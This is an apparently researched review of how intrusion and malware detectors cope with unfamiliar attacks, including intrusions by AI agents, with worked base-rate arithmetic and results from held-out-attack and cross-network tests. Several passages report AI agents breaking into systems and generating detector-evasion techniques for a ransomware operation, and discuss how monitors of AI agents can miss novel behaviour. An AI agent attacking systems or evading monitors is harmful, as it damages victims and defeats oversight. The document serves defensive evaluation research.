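# How well security detectors recognize attacks carried out by AI agents

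## How security detectors work and why unfamiliar behavior defeats them

A security detector reads records of activity on computers and networks and flags some activity or files as suspicious. These records, called telemetry, show which programs started, which machines exchanged data, and which accounts logged in and from where. When a detector flags something, it raises an alert, and a person or another program decides whether the alert needs a response, a step called triage. Even a small office produces far more telemetry than anyone could read, so an attack that no detector flags can easily go unnoticed until the damage shows.

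Engineers build detectors from past attacks or from a description of normal activity. Until recently, people directed nearly all of those attacks and did most of the ordinary work. Language model agents now do some of both. These agents are language models that run in a loop with tools, such as a command line, and choose each action based on the results of the last. Kramarz (2026), in *One breach, please, and make no mistakes*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, points to autonomous agents built inside AI labs that have attacked public infrastructure. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. How well the older detectors recognize such attacks is an open question. The same question applies to AI monitors, the models and classifiers that read an agent's inputs, internal states, reasoning or actions and flag misuse or misbehavior,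 because their makers also built them from examples.

### Four kinds of detector

A signature is a fixed pattern taken from a known attack. The simplest is a file hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that identifies it. Antivirus software works partly by computing the hash of a download and looking it up in a list of known malicious files. A match is close to proof that the file is malicious. But changing a single byte of the file gives it a new hash, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group at the American nonprofit MITRE, points out in *Project Goal*. The lookup then finds no match.

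Signature-based detection is old but still widely used. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Feng and Sakurai, 2025) describes how Snort, a 1998 program that compares network traffic with a library of attack patterns, is now part of Cisco's commercial firewalls. It reports that such systems are highly accurate on known attacks but miss new ones, need constant updates, and struggle with attacks that unfold in stages, because each stage may look harmless on its own.

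A behavioral rule fires on an action, no matter which file performs it, just as a shop's door alarm sounds when a tagged coat passes, no matter who carries it. For example, an analyst might write a rule that fires whenever a program other than the browser opens the file where the browser stores passwords. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* gives the example of a rule that fires whenever someone schedules a new task on a machine.

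An anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags departures from it. For example, a bank may call a customer about a card payment in a country the customer has never visited. The bank doesn't need a description of that particular fraud to flag the payment, but the alarm may be false because the customer may be on holiday. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson writes that the great promise of this approach is that it might catch attacks that are new to the detector, as well as insiders who abuse privileges they legitimately hold. He also warns that a patient attacker can teach the system to treat the attacker's activity as normal.

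A supervised classifier is a model that engineers train on labeled examples, here "malicious" or "harmless", to label new ones. Spam filters are a familiar example. The classifier uses only the features its engineers chose, which are measurable properties such as the words in a message, the size and timing of network packets, or the system functions a program calls.

These kinds overlap in practice, and most organizations run several together. They also differ in how much an attacker must change to get past them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has worked this out in some detail for rules, starting from the Pyramid of Pain, a diagram by the security analyst David Bianco that ranks the traces of an attack by what it costs the attacker to alter them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense sorts traces into five levels:

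1. values that cost almost nothing to change, such as file hashes, network addresses and domain names;
2. traces of tools the attacker brings along;
3. traces of tools already on the victim's machine;
4. behavior that some ways of carrying out a technique require;
5. behavior that every way of carrying it out requires.

A detector that works at the top level is hard to avoid, but its precision, the share of its alerts that are real, is harder to keep high. Detectors that match file hashes have high precision, whereas those that look for behavior can also flag harmless people, who do many of the same things as intruders. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) gives the example of a program that looks up a machine's network settings. Intruders do this to find their way around, but the action is not malicious in itself, and the usual records don't show the intent behind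 it. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) argues that defenders can often determine the intent from context, such as the chain of actions around the ambiguous one. That may be true, but only if the telemetry includes the context and the context still means what it used to.

### Why learning from examples favors the familiar

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in 2010, in *Outside the Closed World*, that detectors that learn mostly have the same problem as signatures. Their argument drew on practical experience as well as theory, since Paxson had written the network monitor now called Zeek. They started by asking why hardly anyone ran learning-based anomaly detectors in daily operations. Researchers had published many that learned from network traffic, and machine learning was already succeeding in product recommendation, character recognition and spam filtering.

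The paper's explanation was that learning systems are much better at finding things similar to what they have met before than at finding something new. An online bookshop matches a customer's purchases with similar purchases. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, and only has to decide which a new message resembles more. An anomaly detector for intrusions has examples only of normal traffic, and must treat anything unlike them as a possible attack. That inference is sound only if the examples cover all normal traffic. The "closed world" of the title is the assumption that anything not listed as belonging to a class lies outside it. This assumption fails on real networks, where traffic varies wildly from hour to hour even with no attacker present.

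Sommer and Paxson added several difficulties that make intrusion detection worse than the bookshop's problem:

- A poor book recommendation costs nothing much, but each false alert takes an analyst's time and one missed intrusion can cost a company its data.
- An anomaly detector reports that something is unusual, while the operator needs to know whether it is an attack; they called this distance the semantic gap.
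- Sound evaluation is hard, partly because organizations rarely publish real traffic.

They advised narrowing a detector's task to a specific kind of attack and understanding why it produces its output, rather than giving up on machine learning.

Their argument is based on the field's record, not on an experiment that isolates novelty as the cause. Its prediction has held up fairly well. Fifteen years later, Feng and Sakurai still find that detectors based on neural networks face significant challenges in practical deployment, after more than two decades of development. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since such systems can fail in practice for more ordinary reasons, such as cost.

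Whether an attack resembles earlier ones depends on which features the detector measures, though. A script that an agent has just written is new to a detector that compares bytes, but it may look entirely familiar to one that records which files a program opens and where it sends data. A detector's ability to recognize a new attack therefore depends on how much the attack differs from known ones in the features that detector measures.

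### Distribution shift

Statisticians have a precise way to say this. Let x stand for the features of an event and y for its true label, 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of features and label. Distribution shift is a difference between the joint distribution behind the data a detector was built on and the one behind the data it meets in use:

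P_build(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y).

*CITADEL* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious Android apps, writes the same condition with dates in place of "build" and "use": there are two times at which the joint distributions differ. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y),

and which factor moves makes a good deal of difference. Here P(y | x) is the probability that an event with features x is malicious, and P(x | y) is how often events of a given class have those features.

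In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Some kinds of event become more common and others rarer, but an event of a given kind is as likely to be malicious as before. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, give the example of programs that call certain system functions more or less often over the years. The shift would not harm a detector that had learned P(y | x) exactly, but a real detector can become much less accurate because it learned from few examples in the region where events now fall, so its output there is closer to a guess.

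Label shift is a change in P(y), the overall share of events that are malicious, while P(x | y) stays fixed. Barbero and colleagues give the example of malware becoming more prevalent. Attacks and harmless events each look the same as before, so the detector catches the same share of attacks and wrongly flags the same share of harmless events. But because the mix of events changes, so does the proportion of alerts that are real attacks.

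Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the same features now go with a different label, or with the same label less reliably. When this happens over time, it is called concept drift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) reports that Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who standardized this vocabulary in 2012, consider concept shift the hardest type. More data from before the shift does not help, because the old labels are now wrong.

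A detection rule can become less reliable even if attackers change nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that programs other than the browser open the saved-password file 100 times a month across a security company's customers, and that intruders are responsible for 90 of those times. A rule that flags this action is right 90% of the time. Then the customers install coding agents, which open the same file 900 times a month during harmless work. The rule still catches the intruders all 90 times, but the probability that a flagged action is malicious falls to 90 in 1,000, or 9%.

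Security researchers often use "concept drift" for every form of shift, which Barbero and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of working out how much each form contributes to a detector's error. The narrow sense, a change in P(y | x), is still worth keeping because researchers disagree about how much of it there is. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) holds that the sources of drift in malware affect only the distribution of inputs, which would make all of it covariate shift. *ADAPT* (2025) holds that the main driver is the evolving behavior of malware and that this changes the relation between features and labels. These positions are closer than they sound, because whether new malware causes concept drift depends partly on the detector's features. If the features are rich enough to distinguish new malware from harmless software, only P(x)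 changes. If they are too coarse, the new malware looks the same to the detector as harmless programs, and P(y | x) changes. Barbero and colleagues define this second case as a new family of malware that is indistinguishable from benign applications *given the feature representation*.

### Drift and evasion

The behavior that a detector monitors can shift without anyone intending it. When a software company updates a widely used library, both harmless and malicious programs may start to make different system calls. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* lists such updates among the sources of drift. A firm's network traffic also changes when its staff move to remote work.

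In adversarial evasion, someone deliberately alters an attack so that a detector will misclassify it. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, places evasion at the deployment stage, when the model is finished and the attacker can change only its inputs. It separates this from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training, for example by adding bad examples to the data. Lara-Gutierrez, Fernandez-Gago and Onieva (2025), in *A Framework for Drift Detection and Adaptation*, treat drift and evasion together because both create a mismatch between the training data and the data in operation. The remedies differ, however, because retraining on recent data lets a detector catch up with a library update, whereas an attacker who is watching the detector will respond to the retraining.

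In malware, concept drift and deliberate evasion are hard to separate. Barbero and colleagues attribute drift there to the profit motive of malware writers, who keep changing their programs to avoid detection, so the drift a defender measures over five years is partly the accumulated result of many acts of evasion. Intrusions by AI agents may be different. An agent may write a new script for each step because that is the easiest way to get the step done. The script will match no signature, even if neither the agent nor its operator thought about detectors. That would count as drift, even though it looks like evasion to the defender.

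### Why a small rise in false alarms does so much damage

Detectors are usually described by their recall, the share of attacks they flag, and their false positive rate, the share of harmless events they wrongly flag. An analyst with a queue of alerts wants to know how many of them are real. Neither number measures this, because it also depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

An illustrative network has one million events a day, 100 of them malicious. A detector with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 99 of the malicious events and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 9% of its alerts are real. If unfamiliar behavior by attackers and harmless users lowers recall to 60% and raises the false positive rate to 0.5%, the detector flags 60 malicious events and about 5,000 harmless ones, and about 1.2% of its alerts are real. The middle rows of the table change one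 number at a time.

| Recall | False positive rate | Malicious events flagged | Malicious events missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1 | about 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 60 | 40 | about 1,000 | 5.7% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 99 | 1 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 60 | 40 | about 5,000 | 1.2% |

The analyst's queue got worse mostly because the false positive rate rose, though by less than half a percentage point. Missed attacks are a separate problem, and they never appear in the queue.

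Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. He began with a medical test that is 99% accurate and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy are so numerous that 1% of them swamps the sick. People tend to ignore the underlying frequency when they judge such cases, and the name for the mistake is the base-rate fallacy. For intrusions, with I for an intrusion and A for an alert, Bayes' theorem gives

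P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I)].

Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen workstations that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which touches about ten records. P(I), the probability that a record belongs to an intrusion, is then 20 in a million. If the detector catches every intrusion, two thirds of its alerts are real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are real at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share of real alerts at the lower false alarm rate drops only to 58%. He concluded that a detector is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognizes attacks.

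Axelsson's inputs are assumptions that he called subjective. He assumed one security officer with other duties, who could tolerate perhaps half the alerts being false. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that the real tolerance would be lower. But the conclusion does not depend on these details, because any plausible network has vastly more harmless events than malicious ones.

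Axelsson also reported on an evaluation that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the American military research agency. Detection rates fell sharply when the testers used attacks previously unknown to the detectors, but false alarm rates did not rise to match. Axelsson conjectured that this was an artifact of the test, because the testers had varied the attacks between training and test but not the background traffic. The test therefore could not measure how the detectors would handle new but harmless activity. He could not check his conjecture because export restrictions kept the data from him. If he was right, a test with new attacks and old background traffic measures missed attacks but not the false alarms that new harmless activity would cause, and by the arithmetic above, those false alarms may be the bigger problem.

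This calculation is for single events, but an intrusion usually consists of many, which helps the defender. If each of ten steps had an independent 60% chance of raising an alert, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 10,000. However, the chances are unlikely to be independent. A detector that misses one step because the agent works in an unfamiliar way will probably miss the next for the same reason.

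### What an agent could change about an attack

An AI agent could plausibly carry out an attack differently from a human in at least four ways. It can work fast, without pausing to sleep or read. Many copies can work in parallel. It can reach the same result through a different series of commands each time, whereas human intruders tend to have habits. And it can write new code for each attack instead of reusing a tool that defenders have catalogued.

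Other parts of an attack look much harder to change. An intruder who wants a company's data still has to get into its network, obtain passwords or access keys to move between machines, reach the data and usually carry it out. Sophos (2026), a security company that investigates thousands of incidents a year, describes an operation in which agents produced nearly 80 software modules and more than 70 evasion techniques, doing in days what would have taken weeks of manual trial. The operator then deployed ransomware and stole data. Sophos still holds that AI is changing the speed and shape of security work more than the fundamentals of intrusion, because attackers must take these same steps and defenders can observe the channels through which data leaves. Sophos has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells that monitoring, though the claim is specific enough to be tested.

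The hypothesis is that, of the five levels of traces, agents make the bottom ones nearly useless to defenders and leave the top ones mostly intact. Signatures should suffer most. Behavioral rules aimed at what every version of a technique requires should still detect agents' attacks, but they should also raise false alarms when harmless agents do the same things for good reasons. The performance of supervised classifiers should depend on which traces their features record. The hypothesis gives no clear prediction for anomaly detectors, because inhuman speed should stand out on a network of human users but much less on one where half the accounts belong to software agents.

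Two findings would count against this hypothesis. If agents mostly use well-known attack tools, signatures will still catch them, and the worry about new code is premature. If behavioral rules don't fire when an agent steals passwords, even though the telemetry records the theft, then the supposedly fixed parts of an attack are less fixed than Sophos and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense believe. If the rules do fire but nobody reviews the alerts in time, the defender still loses the data, but that doesn't count against the hypothesis.

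## Network intrusion classifiers tested on attacks they were not trained on

Most network intrusion classifiers work on flows. A flow summarizes one exchange between two machines, including how long it lasted, how many packets each side sent, how large the packets were and how much time passed between them. To build training data, researchers run attacks on a test network at known times from known machines, record the traffic, and label each flow as harmless or as a particular attack. A learning algorithm then looks for combinations of features that separate the labels. The finished classifier scores each new flow and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold.

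The research relies heavily on a few public datasets. NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of data from 1999. UNSW-NB15 dates from 2015, and the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded CIC-IDS2017 in July 2017 and the larger CSE-CIC-IDS2018 about a year later. People scripted the attacks in all of these datasets, years before language model agents could carry out intrusions. Tests on them therefore measure how well classifiers handle unfamiliar attacks by people, and the results may not apply to attacks by agents.

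### Why the usual test gives near-perfect scores

The usual test shuffles the flows, trains on a random 70% and tests on the rest. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, repeated a published experiment of this kind on CIC-IDS2017. Like the original, it gave an F1 score of 0.997 for a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote. F1 combines precision P and recall R,

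F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and equals 1 only for a classifier that catches every attack and raises no false alarm.

But flows from the same attack closely resemble each other. A program that guesses passwords may open thousands of almost identical connections in an hour, and shuffling puts some of them in the training data and the rest in the test data. The classifier can then score well by recognizing near-copies of its training data. Campos prevented this by holding out one whole attack campaign at a time, and the best F1 on CIC-IDS2017 fell to 0.596.

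Faulty data seems to have caused much of that fall. On a corrected version of the same traffic, the best classifier reached 0.949 with whole campaigns held out. Zaro (2026) also used corrected data in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. One test used the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic for training and the latest 30% for testing. Three classifiers caught between 96% and 99.8% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of about 1.5% instead of the intended 1%. On clean data, then, classifiers detect later examples of the attacks they were trained on fairly well.

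### Known faults in the datasets

Users of CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 reported errors for years. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, wrongly constructed flows, incoherent timestamps and wrong labels. Many of these errors came from CICFlowMeter, the program that turned the recorded packets into flows. One group of researchers repaired the program and ran it on the original recordings to produce "improved" editions of both datasets. Another group rewrote the program and used it on the original recordings to produce a third dataset, LYCOS-IDS2017.

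Some errors were in the recordings themselves. According to *NetSentry* (2022), the traffic for two attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contains only connection requests and resets. One of the two was supposed to be password guessing against a file server, but the connections never opened, so no guesses could get through. A classifier could score perfectly on those flows without learning anything about password guessing. *NetSentry* removed the mislabeled traffic and recorded some of its own.

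The corrected editions still differ from real monitoring. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that even the patched CICFlowMeter lacks a standard rule for when to close a long-running flow and start a new one. The same connection may therefore produce different features in the dataset and in a company's own network.

Relabeling cannot fix other problems, which come from how the laboratories set up their machines. Every packet carries a counter called time-to-live, whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, note that different machines generated the attacks and the harmless traffic in UNSW-NB15, so a classifier can separate the two by this counter alone. Campos suspected a similar problem in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where a classifier was surprisingly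 good at detecting cross-site scripting. That attack plants malicious code in web pages, and flow records don't include page contents.

### Leaving out one kind of attack

Zaro's main experiment removed a whole family of attacks from the training data and then tested the classifiers on that family, for six families in turn. The data was the corrected CIC-IDS2017, and each classifier's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless flows. The four classifiers were a random forest, XGBoost (which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), and two neural networks, a convolutional network and a transformer. All four caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families in the training data. The table shows what share of each of the four largest families they caught when that family was left out of training. Denial-of-service attacks overload a machine, and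 the distributed form does so from many sources at once. A port scan tries a machine's network ports to learn which services it runs.

| Family missing from training | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
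| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Average of all six families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

Zaro repeated each experiment five times with different random samples of training flows, and individual runs differed widely from the averages. The transformer caught 88% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The random forest caught over 80% of port scan flows in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. On the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the tree-based models did better (83% and 71% on average), while the convolutional network again caught under 30%.

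Zaro trained two anomaly detectors, which need no examples of attacks, on harmless flows only. At the same 1% false positive rate, they caught on average 10.5% and 4.6% of attack flows. Harmless traffic contains many odd flows, and an attack flow must look stranger than 99% of harmless flows to raise an alert at that setting.

A classifier that reads single packets misses different attacks from one that reads flows. *SAFE-NID* (Matejek, Gehani and colleagues, 2025) left each of 14 attacks in CIC-IDS2017 out of training in turn. The 1% accuracy on novel attacks that its summary reports for existing models describes the worst cases. The convolutional network for which the paper gives full results caught 94% of packets from password guessing against a website and 75% from one denial-of-service tool, but only 21% of distributed denial-of-service packets. All of Zaro's classifiers caught that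 last attack completely, probably because a flood is conspicuous in a flow's packet counts, while each of its packets may look ordinary.

Detection was worst for two password-guessing attacks, both carried out with the tool Patator, one against a file server and the other against a remote login service. When either attack was left out of training, the classifier caught 0.3% of its packets, even though the training data still included the other. Detection depended on how the traffic looked, and the shared tool and purpose did not help.

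Alalawi (2026), in *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, got a much milder result on UNSW-NB15. When any one of six attack families was left out of training, XGBoost still caught at least 98% of that family. For the seventh, fuzzers, which send a program random input to find its weak points, recall fell from 90% to 40%. Alalawi used a default threshold instead of fixing the false positive rate, which may explain part of the difference from Zaro, since a threshold that allows more false alarms also catches more attacks.

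Fuzzers were the attack family hardest to tell from harmless traffic. Shellcode and worms differed more from the other attacks, but XGBoost caught both. Alalawi acknowledges that results from seven families show an association between resembling harmless traffic and being missed, not a proven mechanism. The finding still refines Sommer and Paxson's closed-world argument by suggesting that a classifier can detect a new attack as long as it doesn't look harmless.

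Older work had similar results. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) tested three classifiers for industrial control systems and found them largely unable to detect unknown attacks. When they did detect one, it was mostly because it overlapped with an attack in the training data. Spanos and Kantzavelou (2026), in *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, varied the number of features in two settings and concluded that the apparently near-perfect performance of such classifiers loses its value against unseen attacks. They propose seven criteria for better evaluations.

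By contrast, *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026) reports 99% accuracy on novel attacks with a 2.2% false positive rate. But it labels a data point as a novel attack if the point's distance exceeds a threshold, so the score partly measures how well the system reproduces that rule. Zaro's attack families are real and were not in the classifier's training data, so they are a harder and more relevant test.

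### Moving to another network

A company that buys a classifier usually runs it on a different network from the one that supplied the training data. Atif and Ali tested how well two models, XGBoost and RoBERTa, transfer between networks. RoBERTa is a small language model from 2019, which they fine-tuned on flows written as lines of text. They used versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that share one set of features and contain equal numbers of attacks and harmless flows. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the two models performed almost equally, with F1 scores between 0.97 and 1.

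After training on UNSW-NB15, XGBoost and RoBERTa each caught 87% of the attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but XGBoost also flagged 27% of the harmless flows and RoBERTa flagged 78%. Either rate would produce more false alarms than an analyst could handle. When trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested on UNSW-NB15, both models caught under 4% of the attacks. The two datasets have almost no attack types in common, so this test changes both the network and the attacks.

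Even XGBoost's result probably overstates how well it would perform on a new network. With only time-to-live removed from the features, its F1 on the second network was 0.05. Removing packet lengths as well lowered it to 0.03, and removing three more features raised it to 0.81. Atif and Ali chose the last feature set because it worked on the second network, which a company could not do without labeled attacks from its own network. The F1 on the first network stayed at 0.997 throughout, so the usual test did not reveal the problem.

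Matejek and colleagues found the same lopsided pattern between UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017. Their classifier flagged 82% of harmless packets in CIC-IDS2017 after training on the older UNSW-NB15, and missed nearly all attacks in UNSW-NB15 after training on CIC-IDS2017. They suggest the cause is the spread of encrypted web traffic between 2015 and 2017. Atif and Ali suggest instead that classifiers trained on the Canadian datasets, including CIC-IDS2017, learn to look for high volume, which the quieter attacks in UNSW-NB15 lack. Both explanations are conjectures, and both could be true.

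Graph neural networks represent machines as points and their connections as lines, so they can use patterns in which machines communicate with each other. *Enhancing GNN Robustness for Network Intrusion Detection via Agent-based Analysis* (Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi, 2025) tested three of these models on a merger of several datasets. One model had an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.92 and 0.88 on single datasets, and another had 0.88, compared with 0.92. The third had 0.79, between its single-dataset scores of 0.81 and 0.63. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the single-dataset scores come from the models' original papers, which used their own data preparation.

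In *Are We There Yet?*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated graph-based detectors on three public datasets and a large new dataset from a company, and found significant discrepancies in performance. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) concludes that differences between papers cannot be attributed to the graph design itself.

### A test set that contained only attacks

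Researchers sometimes use altered versions of known attacks as a stand-in for new ones. Zaro planned to do this and included attack families left out of training only as a check, but the altered attacks turned out to be a poor stand-in. The transformer caught at least 94.6% of flows under moderate alterations, but only 22.8% of flows from new families. New families may be very different from the known attacks, whereas altered flows stay close to the originals.

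Atif and Ali also tested evasion, by moving each attack flow toward the average harmless flow. If x holds the attack's features and μ the harmless average, the altered flow is

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ,

where ε runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (identical to the average). They then corrected values that no real flow could have, such as fractions of a packet. At ε = 0.5, RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.94 and XGBoost 0.77, the reverse of their ranking on a new network.

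An earlier version of this test contained only attacks. Atif and Ali found the error while reviewing their design with the language model Claude, and corrected it. Without harmless flows there is nothing to flag wrongly, so precision is always 1, and a program that labels every flow an attack gets a perfect score. On the second network, both models caught 87% of attacks, so both would have had an F1 of 0.93 on the attacks alone. With the harmless flows included, XGBoost had an F1 of 0.81 and RoBERTa 0.66.

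The corrected evasion test pairs 15,000 altered attacks with 15,000 unaltered harmless flows. RoBERTa flagged under 1% of the harmless flows, so its lead did not come from flagging everything. Atif and Ali also stopped drawing conclusions from ε = 1, where all the altered attacks become the same flow and therefore test only one decision. But the harmless flows still come from the same network as the training data, so the test cannot measure false alarms from new kinds of harmless activity, a limitation Axelsson suspected in the DARPA evaluation.

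XGBoost did far better in Zaro's evasion tests, where it caught over 99% of altered flows. Zaro changed only features that an attacker can influence, about half of the total, and by limited amounts, while Atif and Ali changed 23 of 29 features. Neither study built real packets to match the altered features, so it is unclear how much of either result an attacker could reproduce.

### Whether the classifier's confidence gives a warning

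A missed attack would do less harm if the classifier were at least unsure about it, because an analyst could then look at the doubtful cases. Alalawi tested whether this happens. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the events to which it assigns a probability of 80%, about 80% turn out as predicted. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

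ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where group b holds n_b of the N predictions.

On test data similar to the training data, all three of Alalawi's classifiers had errors of at most 0.03. On the official NSL-KDD test set, which contains 17 attack types absent from the training set, their errors rose to between 0.17 and 0.21. XGBoost caught only 8% of attacks in which an outsider gains access to a machine, and it labeled many unfamiliar attacks harmless with high confidence, so an analyst who reviews only doubtful cases would never see them. On UNSW-NB15, where the training and test data contain the same attack categories, the errors stayed below 0.07.

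Adjusting the probabilities with more data of the old kind didn't help. Adjusting them with 100 labeled records from the new test set cut XGBoost's error from 0.21 to 0.05, and with several thousand such records its recall on the outsider attacks rose from 8% to 55%. This method can be used only after someone has identified and labeled the new attacks. Even then, it didn't restore detection of fuzzers, where recall fell from 40% to 34%.

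### Flagging unfamiliar traffic instead of classifying it

A system may not need to label a new attack correctly if it can detect that the traffic is unlike its training data and pass it to a person. SAFE-NID, by Matejek and colleagues, does this with a second model that monitors the classifier, a small transformer that reads the bytes of a packet. The second model learns which internal states the transformer usually has on harmless packets and on known attacks. When a packet produces an improbable state, the system flags it as unfamiliar, whatever label the transformer gave.

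SAFE-NID was tested on three attacks that the classifiers had mostly missed. With a threshold that also flagged 5% of familiar packets, it flagged all packets from both Patator attacks and 78% from an attack called infiltration. With a threshold that flagged 15% of familiar packets, it flagged 99% of the infiltration packets. Flagging packets based on low confidence in the transformer's output caught only 0.2% of the Patator packets at the 5% setting. So the classifier contained information that the packets were new, but its stated confidence did not reflect it.

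At the 5% setting, the system flags roughly 30 to 125 familiar packets for each packet of the new attack, because familiar packets outnumbered those of the new attack by about 650 to 1,950 to one in these tests. On the illustrative network from the previous section, with a million events a day, 5% would mean 50,000 flags a day. Grouping packets by connection would shorten the list, but Matejek and colleagues say that some networks could not tolerate this rate. Zaro tried a simpler form of rejection at a 1% false positive rate, and it raised XGBoost's average on new families from 40% to 53% but lowered the random forest's from 76% to 67%.

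The transformer is also slow, taking about 2.4 milliseconds per packet, roughly 17 times as long as the simplest network tested. The second model adds very little to that time. The paper does not consider an attacker who knows about the safeguard and shapes packets to get past it.

Unfamiliar traffic is not always malicious, either. When Matejek and colleagues gave the system packets from a different dataset, half of them harmless, it flagged 73% to 78% of the packets at the 5% setting. A novelty detector should flag unfamiliar packets, but someone still has to work out which ones are attacks.

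### What the results imply about language model agents

These percentages show that a high score on known attacks is a poor predictor of the score on new ones, but they don't estimate how often a classifier would catch an agent. If an agent runs a standard password-guessing tool, the tool sends much the same packets as it would for a person, so a classifier trained on that tool's traffic should detect it about as well as when a person runs it. New code makes no difference to a flow classifier unless it changes the traffic. An agent that works through a few encrypted connections to services that employees also use is more worrying, because its flows could resemble harmless ones, as the fuzzers' flows did.

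Harmless agents may be the more immediate problem, because they add a kind of background traffic that none of the four datasets contains. The nearest available evidence comes from the cross-network tests, in which classifiers flagged up to 82% of harmless traffic. Installing a few agents changes a company's traffic much less than moving to a different network would, so this figure shows the risk of false alarms but probably does not predict their rate.

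*ANT* (2026) describes its dataset as the first dedicated to network traffic from agents running on users' machines. It contains 3,114 episodes across 20 tasks and 276,417 flows. The 13 methods tested recognized distinctive traffic patterns but did poorly on rare behaviors and on differences in meaning that barely affect the traffic. The dataset is meant for auditing what agents do, so it doesn't show how well classifiers detect intrusions by agents. A direct test would record intrusions by agents and by people on the same network, with harmless agents running in the background, and compare recall on the two kinds of intrusion at a fixed false positive rate.

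## Malware classifiers as malware changes over the years

Malware researchers have archives of millions of real programs with dates, so they can train a classifier on one year's programs and test it on later ones to measure how much worse it gets at detecting real attacks. Malware writers were trying to evade antivirus products throughout those years, but not the researchers' own classifiers. The decline without language models is the baseline for judging whether language models make detectors go out of date faster.

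Most of this research uses Android apps, because the University of Luxembourg keeps a large public archive of them called AndroZoo. The labels usually come from VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with about 70 antivirus products. Researchers commonly label an app harmless if no product flags it and malicious if at least four do, and they discard the rest.

### Two mistakes that hid the decline

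Published F1 scores for Android malware classifiers once reached 0.99. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) traced much of this success to two mistakes in testing. They reran two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. DREBIN gives a weight to each permission an app requests, each sensitive system function it calls and each network address it contains. MaMaDroid applies a random forest to patterns in how an app's functions call each other.

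The first mistake is temporal bias, which can arise when a classifier trains on apps newer than those it is tested on. The usual test shuffles apps from all years before splitting them into training and test sets, so a classifier may train on a 2016 version of some malware and then be tested on the 2015 version. Temporal bias can also arise when the harmless and malicious apps come from different years. A classifier can then score well by telling new apps from old ones, for instance by their use of system functions that didn't exist when the malware appeared.

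Spatial bias is an unrealistic ratio of malicious to harmless apps. Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10% malware as realistic for Android, based on estimates between 6% and 18.8%. MaMaDroid's best published score came from a collection with 86% malware. Such a high share inflates any classifier's score. If 90% of the apps are malicious, a program that flags every app has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. The same program's F1 is only 0.18 if 10% of the apps are malicious.

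The table shows F1 scores with and without each mistake. The malware share applies to both training and test data.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Years shuffled, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Years shuffled, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

In the third row, the dates are in the right order, so the classifiers had aged, but the unrealistic ratio almost completely hid the effect. Their scores are about the same as those of a program that flags everything.

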